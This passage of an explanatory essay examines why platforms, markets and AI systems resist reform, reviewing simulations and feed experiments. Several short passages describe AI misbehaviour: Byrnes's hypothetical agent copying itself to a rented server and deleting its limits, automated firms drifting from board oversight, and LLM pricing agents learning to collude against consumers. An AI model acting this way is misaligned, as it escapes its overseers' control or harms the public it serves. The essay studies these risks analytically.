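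Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the post that competition alone does not explain the disaster. If each company's AI served its shareholders well, it could compete hard and still spend the proceeds on what they wanted, including food and air. He thought shareholders would lose little wealth this way. In his example, an owner who saves 95 percent of income while everyone else saves 99 percent loses only about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

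Critch replied that serving shareholders well is a matter of degree. A company's board might at first hold regular meetings to check an automated chief executive's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them to keep up with its rivals. Every board would like the others to stop cutting meetings, but they fail to agree. Christiano answered that a system which keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants is clearly misaligned, and that fixing the misalignment would prevent the disaster. Carl Shulman added that a few governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time.

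Much of this disagreement depends on how much ground firms lose to competitors when they show restraint. Suppose half of a market belongs to firms that limit a harmful feature and grow by 9 percent a year, while the rest grow by 10 percent. After 20 years the restrained firms still have 45 percent of the market. If restraint stops their growth, they have 13 percent. A reviewer of Critch's post criticised it for assuming that markets always adopt the most efficient option, when large firms can remain inefficient for a long time and customers may object. Whether competition could gradually remove people from control of the economy is a larger question than whether it can undo a platform's reforms.

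The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats markets as the slow outer layer of a nested process and planning inside firms as a faster inner layer. This helps explain why changing the goal of one company's software may achieve little. The firm can start pursuing the new goal immediately, but the market will still reward the old one.

### People who depend on the system

In the third version of Critch's story, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web. Governments could do so only by fighting the companies and everyone who depends on them for survival, so they do not shut it down. Others can therefore defend a system even if it does nothing to protect itself.

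Ordinary platforms have less desperate defenders, including owners, advertisers, sellers, and users who like the service. The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why a small group whose members each have a lot at stake often organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a new rule would cost 1,000 sellers £10,000 each and save 20 million shoppers £1 each. The shoppers would gain £20 million and the sellers would lose only £10 million, but each seller would have much more reason to fight the rule than each shopper would have to support it.

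Growing dependence leads to entrenchment, as when a seller's staff, stock and advertising come to suit only one marketplace. Optimising software can speed this up without anyone planning it. Features that make people rely on a service also keep them using it, so engineers who optimise for usage will tend to keep those features.

People who depend on a system may also want to change it. Sellers who need a marketplace, for example, often want lower fees and could support a rule that caps them. On this argument, people will defend the parts of a system they gain from, which may include the platform's existence but not all of its rules. Users defending a withdrawn chatbot and stock exchanges protecting their rules are both examples, although their interests are very different. Compensation or a long time to adapt could weaken this kind of resistance but would not fix a feedback loop in the ranking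 software.

### Would bounded goals make correction easier?

If the trouble comes from goals that always demand more, designers could build systems that aim for enough. Roland Pihlakas, who works on AI safety, proposes giving agents several homeostatic goals, each with a target that they can overshoot as well as miss. The agent tries to minimise a penalty:

penalty = sum of weight × (target − actual value)²

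Suppose a feed's only target is 60 minutes of viewing a day, with a weight of 1. At 50 minutes the penalty is 10 squared, or 100. Raising viewing to 51 minutes cuts the penalty by 19, but going from 59 to 60 cuts it by only 1. Any increase beyond 60 adds to it. With several goals, squaring makes the largest shortfall the most urgent, so the agent has reason to attend to each in turn. Once it has met all its targets, it can stop acting. Pihlakas argues that this makes such agents easier to interrupt and correct than agents that maximise without limit.

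*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares unintended preferences in AI systems to human hunger, which is compatible with being a good person as long as food is easy to get. These preferences become dangerous when the best way to satisfy them is to get around the developers' control, so the essay recommends that developers satisfy them directly when doing so is easy.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the homeostatic proposal by describing an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and which has a slight aversion to effort. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin itself, but it could easily copy its own code, delete that aversion, and run the copy on a rented server. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise the probability of there being 100 paperclips from 99.99 percent to 99.9999 percent. Limiting the number of paperclips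 therefore puts almost no limit on the pursuit of certainty about that number.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and described homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient. He said that making the copy would have a downside for the original agent, which would be responsible for whatever the copy did, and that a well-designed copy would take account of the original's other goals. He also noted that a request for 100 paperclips seldom means keeping 100 in the bin forever. His reply is persuasive for an agent that finishes its task, but less so if the designers have left out an important goal, since the copy would lack it too.

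Bounded goals also create a problem for anyone trying to reform a feed. The further a new rule pushes viewing below the target, the more the software gains from each minute it recovers. Recovering one minute reduces the penalty by 59 when viewing is at 30 minutes, compared with 19 when it is at 50. Ashby's homeostat also had bounded goals, and it rewired itself until it had cancelled his change. A feed with a bounded goal should have little reason to push viewing to three hours a day, but it may resist an outside limit of 30 minutes as strongly as any other optimising system. Its owner could lower the target, but a company that earns more from longer viewing has a reason to raise it again.

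### What the arguments predict for a real platform

| Source of resistance | Prediction | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery by definition | Viewing recovers after an outside push but follows a change in the ranking measure | Viewing stays down after an outside push while the software is free to respond |
| Incentive | Recommenders trained for long-run engagement change users' tastes more than those trained for the next click | Both kinds change tastes equally |
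| Selection | A costly reform lasts if it binds all rivals and erodes if one firm adopts it alone | Firms that reform alone keep their market share for years |
| Dependence | Opposition begins before the change and comes mainly from those with most to lose | People with little at stake oppose it just as strongly |

Selection and dependence lead to opposite predictions about how long a dominant platform will keep a costly reform. Network effects protect it from rivals, so it should be able to afford a reform that would ruin a smaller firm. But it also has the most sellers, advertisers and users who depend on it. If dominant platforms keep voluntary reforms longer than platforms with close rivals do, competition was probably the main obstacle. Dependence is the better explanation if dominant platforms abandon reforms sooner and dependent groups lobby before the reversal.

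The arguments also differ on whether age makes a platform harder to change. A ranking model is no harder to retarget in its tenth year than in its first if its owner can still edit the same line of code. But Hannan and Freeman's theory and the dependence argument both predict that the same reform becomes harder as a platform ages. Researchers could check this by comparing similar rules imposed on platforms of different ages, controlling for size because older platforms are usually larger.

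## Simulations of platforms and of pricing algorithms

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users, with a language model, the type of software behind chatbots, making the users' decisions. They tested six reforms, which produced modest improvements at best. They suggested that the faults of social media may come more from its basic structure than from its ranking algorithms.

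### A small social network run by a language model

Each simulated user had a persona with an age, income, party, religion and interests, drawn from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. The language model GPT-4o-mini expanded these details into a biography. At each of 10,000 steps, the simulation picked a user at random, and GPT-4o-mini decided whether that user would write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another account. Each feed contained five posts from accounts the user followed and five widely reposted ones from other accounts.

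Larooij and Törnberg first ran the platform five times without any reform. A tenth of the users ended up with 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and the Gini index for followers averaged 0.83. If the same number of follows had gone to random accounts, the index would have been about 0.2.

Users also mostly followed members of their own party, a tendency known as homophily. The E–I index, which is the share of links between parties minus the share within them, averaged −0.84. A value of −1 would mean that no links crossed party lines, and −0.84 implies that about 8 percent did. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers, but with a correlation of 0.11, partisanship accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in follower numbers.

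The researchers then ran the platform five times under each reform:

| Reform | What changes | Followers of the most popular account | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 203 | Follower Gini 0.83, homophily −0.84 |
| Chronological feed | Posts from accounts the user does not follow appear newest first | 56 | Follower Gini 0.51; stronger link between extremity and influence |
| Downplaying dominant voices | Posts with few reposts get priority | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
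| Boosting the other party | Posts from political opponents get priority | 188 | Little effect |
| Bridging | Posts that score high for empathy and reasoning get priority | 168 | Homophily −0.74; much weaker link between extremity and influence; slightly more inequality |
| Hiding statistics | Users cannot see repost and follower counts | 190 | More following and reposting, but much the same structure |
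| Hiding biographies | Users cannot read a biography before following someone | 192 | Little effect |

Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to a self-reinforcing loop between reposting and following. A repost reaches people who didn't know the original author, and some of them follow that author. The author's later posts then start with a larger audience and get more reposts. People tend to repost what stirs them or agrees with their politics, so partisan accounts gain most. Reposts also spread through a network already sorted by party, which helps keep new links within the party.

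### How far the reforms reached

Inequality did not resist reform very strongly. The chronological feed removed about half of the inequality in excess of the level expected from random following. Larooij and Törnberg write that the platform's problems arose without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement, but popular posts filled half of every ordinary feed. Inequality fell steeply once a reform stopped this, so ranking by popularity caused much of the inequality in this model.

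Homophily more plausibly held steady. Of the reforms, bridging raised the share of cross-party links the most, from about 8 to 13 percent. Even that gain is uncertain, because one of the five runs without any reform had the same homophily score, −0.74.

Larooij and Törnberg regard their results as upper bounds on what such reforms could achieve, because they applied each one more strictly than a company would. But the four feed reforms changed only the five posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The other five still came through the follower network, where the proposed loop operates, and none of the reforms limited reposting itself. Running the simulation without a repost button would be a more direct test. If users still sorted themselves by party, reposting could not be the main cause.

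The study also compares networks that grew under different rules. It doesn't report what happens when someone imposes a rule on a mature network or later lifts it, so it gives no evidence of a variable returning to its old level. A mature network might be harder to reform than these results suggest, because its most popular accounts already have their followers.

### Can language models stand in for people?

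Some of the homophily may come from the language model. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, had language models choose friends for 50 invented Americans described by gender, age, ethnicity, religion and party. When a model chose for one person at a time, the networks resembled real ones in density, clustering and the distribution of friend counts. But all six models they tried exaggerated how much people choose their friends by party. Giving the invented people interests didn't help, because the interests the model made up followed political stereotypes.

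Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other language models, but this is weak reassurance if language models share the bias. Better evidence comes from their test that hid users' biographies from potential followers, which barely changed homophily, although users' posts may still have revealed their politics.

Simulated populations also tend to be too uniform. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that examined this found less variation in behaviour than among humans. It also cites evidence that results depend on the wording of prompts and the version of the model. Uniformity matters here because change in a real network might begin with an unusual minority, such as people who enjoy arguing with the other side. A simulation that gives everyone typical reactions could leave these people out.

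Larooij and Törnberg had themselves reviewed the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). They concluded that researchers had not done enough to validate such simulations, and that language models might make validation harder because they are so opaque. A later paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), calls for researchers to test whether their results are robust before basing scientific claims on them.

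One form of validation is to compare a simulated intervention with a similar experiment on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, did this for one of their results. They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real Twitter posts at each of 20 steps, and tried several ways of getting them to engage with reliable news:

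| Feed | Engagements with news per step | News as a share of all engagements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.03 | 1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 8% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12% |
| Two added, under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.62 | 41% |

The human comparison was an experiment in which Yu and colleagues got YouTube's algorithm to recommend more news. Each percentage-point increase in news's share of people's recommendations came with a 1.36-point increase in its share of what they watched. In the simulation, the equivalent figures were 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The agreement is encouraging, although the experiment measured viewing and the simulation measured likes, comments, reposts and follows.

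This check doesn't cover the most effective intervention, which was moving news to the top. In the unmodified feed, the first three posts received 70 percent of all engagement. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the language model received all 40 posts as one long text. The order of material in a long text affects such models' output, so Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect.

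The two simulations give different impressions of how easily a feed can change, partly because they contain different feedback loops. Li and colleagues drew a random feed at every step, regardless of what the user had done before, so nothing could undo their interventions. In Larooij and Törnberg's model, each new follow altered later feeds. A simulation can show resistance only if its designers included a loop that could produce it. Randomised trials of chronological feeds on real users avoid this problem because the platform's own loops are already present.

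### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Doubts about simulated people matter less where software sets prices, because a researcher can test the kind of program that a seller might actually use. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Both used Q-learning, which works as follows:

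1. Each program chooses from 15 prices. They range from just below the competitive price, which sellers would charge if each cared only about its immediate profit, to just above the monopoly price, which would maximise their joint profit.
2. The program bases its choice on the prices that both sellers charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs. For each pair, the program stores an estimate of the long-run profit from each of its 15 possible replies, which makes 3,375 estimates.
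3. After each period, it updates the estimate for the reply it has just used. With the settings that the researchers studied most closely, the new estimate is 85 percent of the old one plus 15 percent of the latest evidence. That evidence is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best choice in the next period.
4. At first the program picks prices at random. Over time it more often picks the price with the highest estimate.
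5. Learning ends when neither program's preferred replies have changed for 100,000 periods.

The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through prices. Over 1,000 sessions with these settings, the sellers' average profit was 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented, the figure stayed between 70 and 90 percent.

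### What happens after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues then forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period. After this short price war, both prices climbed back, in most cases reaching their old level within five to seven periods. Forced cuts lasting five periods led to a similar pattern.

Economists call the rival's response punishment, because it makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each seller earns £10 a day at the high price. One undercuts the other and earns £13 that day, then £6, £7, £8 and £9 over the next four days before profits recover. The price cut leaves it £7 worse off overall. In the simulation, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

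This resembles homeostasis. The regulated variable is the pair of prices, and therefore their margin above the competitive level. The record of the last period's prices serves as the sensor, and the programs' learned replies serve as the corrector. In 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to their usual level from all 225 possible starting pairs.

Unlike a thermostat, which starts to heat a cold room at once, the pricing programs respond to a low price with more low prices before raising them. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be hard to explain as a system simply returning to rest after a disturbance, but that it makes sense as punishment. Neither program contains a target price that a regulator could edit. The high price persists because each program's replies make undercutting a bad choice for the other.

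The level prices return to also depends on history and varied from session to session. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A court that ordered one seller to replace its software might therefore see prices fall and later rise again. The learned replies act like the fast loop in Ashby's homeostat, and further learning acts like the slow loop that finds new settings when the old ones fail.

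### Is it really collusion?

Critics have questioned whether any real seller would wait for such a program to learn. With mid-range settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Rivals might also exploit a program that was still experimenting. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in advance. The test with new partners suggests a limit to advance training, because most of the coordination disappeared when a program was paired with an unfamiliar rival.

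The result may also depend on the software's design. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of two settings, which tests those settings thoroughly but does not test other designs. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found that even minor differences in how programs explore can change the outcome.

A more basic objection is that high prices might reflect poor learning. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated Q-learning sellers that chose how much to produce. The sellers held back output, which raises prices, and held back more when they had no memory of past behaviour. A seller without memory cannot punish rivals, so those high prices probably weren't collusion in the economist's sense.

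Calvano and colleagues tested for this and found that their programs priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. In about half of the main sessions, each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's at the prices they normally charged, and on average the programs lost only about 0.2 percent by falling short of the best reply. After unusual prices, however, their replies were rarely all optimal.

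The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes reopened the question of whether pricing programs learn genuine collusion in 2021. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that their critics had studied programs that explore mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn it. Even if they are right, the finding applies only to random exploration, and outsiders seldom know how a firm's software explores.

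### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the long training period because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two copies of GPT-4 in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each model received up to 100 periods of price history, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself in the previous period. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. At one price change a day, 300 periods would take about ten months.

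The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. The first repeated that profit was the goal, and the second stated that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to markedly higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. Models given the first version also responded, when asked, that undercutting increases sales, so the difference did not come from missing information.

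Fish and colleagues looked for the cause of the high prices in the models' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affect prices or merely accompany high ones, the researchers reset the simulation to earlier points, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The models then set substantially higher prices. This is evidence that the content of the notes affects prices, although it doesn't establish that the aim of avoiding price wars is the main reason prices were high. The models also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with lower prices for several periods, and the response faded over time, as it had with Q-learning.

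An August 2026 update of the study reports that the results hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The results also extend to markets with more than one product. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models setting the sales quantities of several goods divided the market between them.

Keppo and colleagues asked whether collusion would persist among sellers as varied as real ones. They used an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and told "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a longer period than "short-sighted" ones.

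| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
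| Five patient | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but differences in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller did not weaken collusion either, though three sellers took longer than two to reach a stable price. With five sellers, the high prices largely disappeared. Collusion was more persistent among Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs, where four sellers still achieved 56 percent of the possible profit gain.

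Fish and colleagues found that their results held when sellers used different pricing agents, which seems to conflict with Keppo and colleagues' results for mixed algorithms. The way the agents differed in each study may explain the apparent conflict. Two language models of unequal size could still coordinate, but a Q-learning program apparently could not interpret a language model's price signals.

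The high prices in these simulations depend on the sellers' instructions, which an owner can easily change. Keppo and colleagues found that another model, GPT-5-mini, responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But an owner who profits from high prices has little reason to give such instructions. A regulator who reads the existing instructions may find nothing wrong, because neither version that Fish and colleagues used mentions collusion.

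### From a possible mechanism to a real one

Simulations can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome. Calvano and colleagues' experiment showed that simple pricing programs can learn to punish undercutting without being designed to, which could reasonably have been doubted before. But a simulation can't show whether high prices in a real market come from this mechanism or from rising costs, a shortage of competitors, or managers who coordinate in person.

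If an outcome disappears when a mechanism is removed from a simulation, as it did when the programs had no memory, then the outcome depends on that mechanism in that model. Real markets may produce the same outcome in other ways. Evidence that the mechanism operates in real markets has to come from those markets, for example from German petrol stations or from flats whose landlords use rent-setting software.

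Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could subpoena a firm's pricing program and run it in a close copy of the market under investigation. Investigators could then force a price cut and see how the program responds, which they could not do with a human manager. If the program punished the cut, they would still need the firm's price records to find out whether it had done the same to real competitors.

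## Randomised experiments on recommendation feeds

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this choice to test the effects of turning the algorithm on and off, without the company's help.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

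The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76 percent used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people switched feeds and others stayed on the one they had, so each direction of switching had its own control group. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85 percent of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

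Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching it on had no detectable effect on party identification or hostility towards the other party. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these measures.

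| At the end of the study | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Thinks investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers much like those of its long-standing users. Long-standing users who switched it off gave about the same answers as before.

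Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts that people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts from political activists (27 percent instead of 22) and far fewer from news organisations (11 percent instead of 27). It also showed somewhat more conservative content. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in their chronological feed.

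The researchers checked this with a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of a participant's feeds, including the one they weren't using. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Anyone who then switched the algorithm off would therefore have returned to a different chronological feed from the one they had left. This evidence comes from only the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end.

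If this explanation is right, X's feed shows hysteresis without any self-correcting feedback. The algorithm changes which accounts people follow, and neither switching it off nor reforming the ranking alone would reverse those changes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may be why trials that paid people to leave Facebook altogether had political effects, since leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. One such trial reduced polarisation in 2018. Another, in 2020, appeared to reduce support for Trump, although the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

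### How strong is the evidence for hysteresis?

The experiment tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different people, so nobody switched it on and then off again. The "on" result comes from 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the "off" result from 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed. The chronological users were slightly older, more often had a college degree, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and got similar results, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still matter. For example, people who like to control what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to losing it.

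Chance is a less likely explanation. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. Instead, it rose by an estimated 0.02, with a 95 percent range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 based on the published p-value.

A slow return is harder to exclude. If the algorithm had once moved its long-standing users by 0.12 on the index, and 5 percent of that effect faded each week after they switched it off, the index would have fallen by about 0.04 after seven weeks. That is only just outside the range, so the experiment is good evidence against a quick return but can barely distinguish hysteresis from a slow fade. A better test would take the people who had switched the algorithm on, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and follow everyone for several more months. Asking some of them to unfollow the accounts they had added would also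 test the proposed mechanism.

### The 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram

Earlier evidence had suggested that feed algorithms have little effect on politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

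This trial only switched the algorithm off. If years of algorithmic ranking had already shaped whom people followed and what they believed, switching it off for three months might not have changed their attitudes, even if the ranking had once changed them a lot. The null result is evidence about what a late reform would achieve, but much weaker evidence about the algorithm's earlier effects. Differences between the platforms, their owners and the two periods could also explain why the X experiment found political effects.

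A companion trial removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, as writing that neither change reduced polarisation and that removing reshared posts reduced political knowledge. This is some evidence against Larooij and Törnberg's idea that reposting drives the faults of social networks. However, everyone else on Facebook could still repost, and participants kept their existing networks.

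### Did Meta change the comparison?

During the trial, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the control group's feed. In the trial, untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Using separate data on views of news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share fell by about 24 percent from election day, 3 November 2020, until early March 2021.

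A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have affected the result. With untrustworthy content on the chronological feed set at 100, the algorithmic feed had 59, a gap of 41 percent. If the measures cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24 percent throughout the trial, it would have been 59 / 0.76 = 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22 percent. If they worked only from election day, for 51 of the trial's 91 days, the figure would have been about 68 and the gap 32 percent. In both cases the algorithm still reduces untrustworthy content, but by less than the trial reported.

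The 24 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing different periods without a control group, and because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the trial, that the company had been open about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time. They agreed that readers should not apply the results to other periods but stood by their overall conclusions.

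That concession seems right. The dispute weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm does much to filter out misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, although that finding also now rests on a comparison with an unusually cautious feed. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary on a later study of Facebook in 2020, criticises that study for counting anything the fact-checking system missed as trustworthy. The commentary cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught.

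Facebook's emergency measures were also an intervention. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Some moved a post down the feed in proportion to the estimated probability that it broke the rules. Facebook withdrew several by early December 2020 and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, in some cases only for a few weeks. It dropped some changes to groups after an internal study found that they reduced growth too much for the harm they prevented. Nothing in this account suggests that the ranking software undid the measures while they were in force. If the account is right, the obstacle to keeping them was the company's own decision.

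Researchers can't settle these questions by repeating the trial because, as Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Facebook and Instagram have changed too much since 2020. Instagram's feed, for example, became far more algorithmic soon after the trial, under pressure from TikTok.

### How one video may have changed a feed

Any lasting effect in the X and Meta trials could be in people's habits, opinions and networks. The sleep campaign on the Chinese video platform offers evidence that the ranking software also changed.

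From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted the reminders, which 28 celebrities had recorded, to a random tenth of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so nobody received more than one boosted video. An average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Only 18 percent of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so the effect on those reached must have been much larger. They estimated it at 93 percent of average late-night use. That average includes the third of users who never opened the app at night that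 week, so the proportional rise among the people reached was probably smaller. Among users who hadn't used the app at night the week before, late-night use may have fallen slightly, as the campaign intended, but this result was only marginally significant.

Total use stayed almost 1 percent higher for six weeks after the campaign, but from the seventh week the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on late-night use also faded but was still significant in the eighth week.

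Luo and colleagues explain this persistence with their model of the inaction zone. Let θ be a user's true taste for celebrity content, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the platform's estimate of it. New data would move the estimate by ω(θ − m), where the weight ω is larger when the data are more informative. Because updating has a cost, the platform changes its ranking only if this movement exceeds a threshold.

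Suppose a user's true taste for celebrities, θ, is 0.9, the platform's estimate, m, is 0.5, and the threshold for changing the ranking is 0.1. Since the feed rarely shows this user celebrities, ordinary viewing reveals little about that taste. If ω is 0.1, the estimate would move by only 0.04, which is too little to change the ranking. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the ranking adjusts to 0.7. When the campaign ends, ordinary viewing gives the platform no reason to return to 0.5, because the new estimate is closer to the user's true taste.

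### Did the software really learn?

Luo and colleagues inferred the software's retraining from several patterns, since nobody observed it. The clearest pattern is a change in what the platform recommended. The table shows how much a category's share of recommendations rose or fell relative to the control group.

| Category | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | +3.9% | +3.9% |
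| Anime and comics | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Civic news | −1.1% | −0.9% |
| Books | −2.4% | −2.4% |

Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the campaign tended to gain the most. This is consistent with the algorithm having updated its estimates of users' interests. However, games gained more than celebrity entertainment itself, which counts slightly against that explanation.

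Several rival explanations don't involve learning by the algorithm. One is the novelty of the reminders, but that should have worn off quickly and should not have changed the share of videos about books. Advertising is a more serious rival, because a celebrity's appearance could make viewers want more celebrity videos. Viewers should then have become more likely to watch the celebrity-related videos they were offered. But they became more likely to watch almost every kind of video, and the increase had no significant link to how closely a video was related to celebrities. A general increase in attachment to the platform could explain this, but the time people spent on live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, did not change. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully exclude such an effect.

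They also argue that the algorithm should have learned most about people it had previously shown a moderate amount of celebrity content, since its estimates of their tastes were least certain. The largest changes were in these middle groups, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

Habit remains a plausible alternative explanation. Luo and colleagues reject it, arguing that habits would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. But if the campaign kept some people up late, and people watch more games and anime late at night, an algorithm that only followed their viewing would produce a similar change without discovering any hidden taste. The most direct test would be to freeze the ranking model for a random half of each group, which the experiment did not do. Retraining is therefore a likely but unproven explanation.

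Whichever explanation is right, it is inaccurate to say that this feed returned to its old state. Averaged over the eight weeks after the campaign, its mix of recommendations differed from the control group's about as much as it had during the campaign. The feed also moved towards more viewing, which its ranking favours. A campaign's failure to change such a feed in the intended way is not evidence that the feed is hard to change. A single video may have been enough to change this one, but the company wanted less late-night viewing while its software was rewarded for more.

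### Changing what people see

Some experiments have changed outcomes in the intended direction by targeting particular content. In a trial published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts up or down. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

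Gauthier and colleagues switched X's whole algorithm on or off and found no effect on this kind of hostility. Turning off an algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. The Meta trial's chronological feed, for example, contained less uncivil content on Facebook but more political content. Piccardi and colleagues instead changed the position of one kind of post and measured the attitude it was most likely to affect.

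The extension reordered posts after X had selected them, so X's software could not move them back. If X itself demoted hostile posts by making hostility one of many factors in its ranking, later retraining might offset part of the change.

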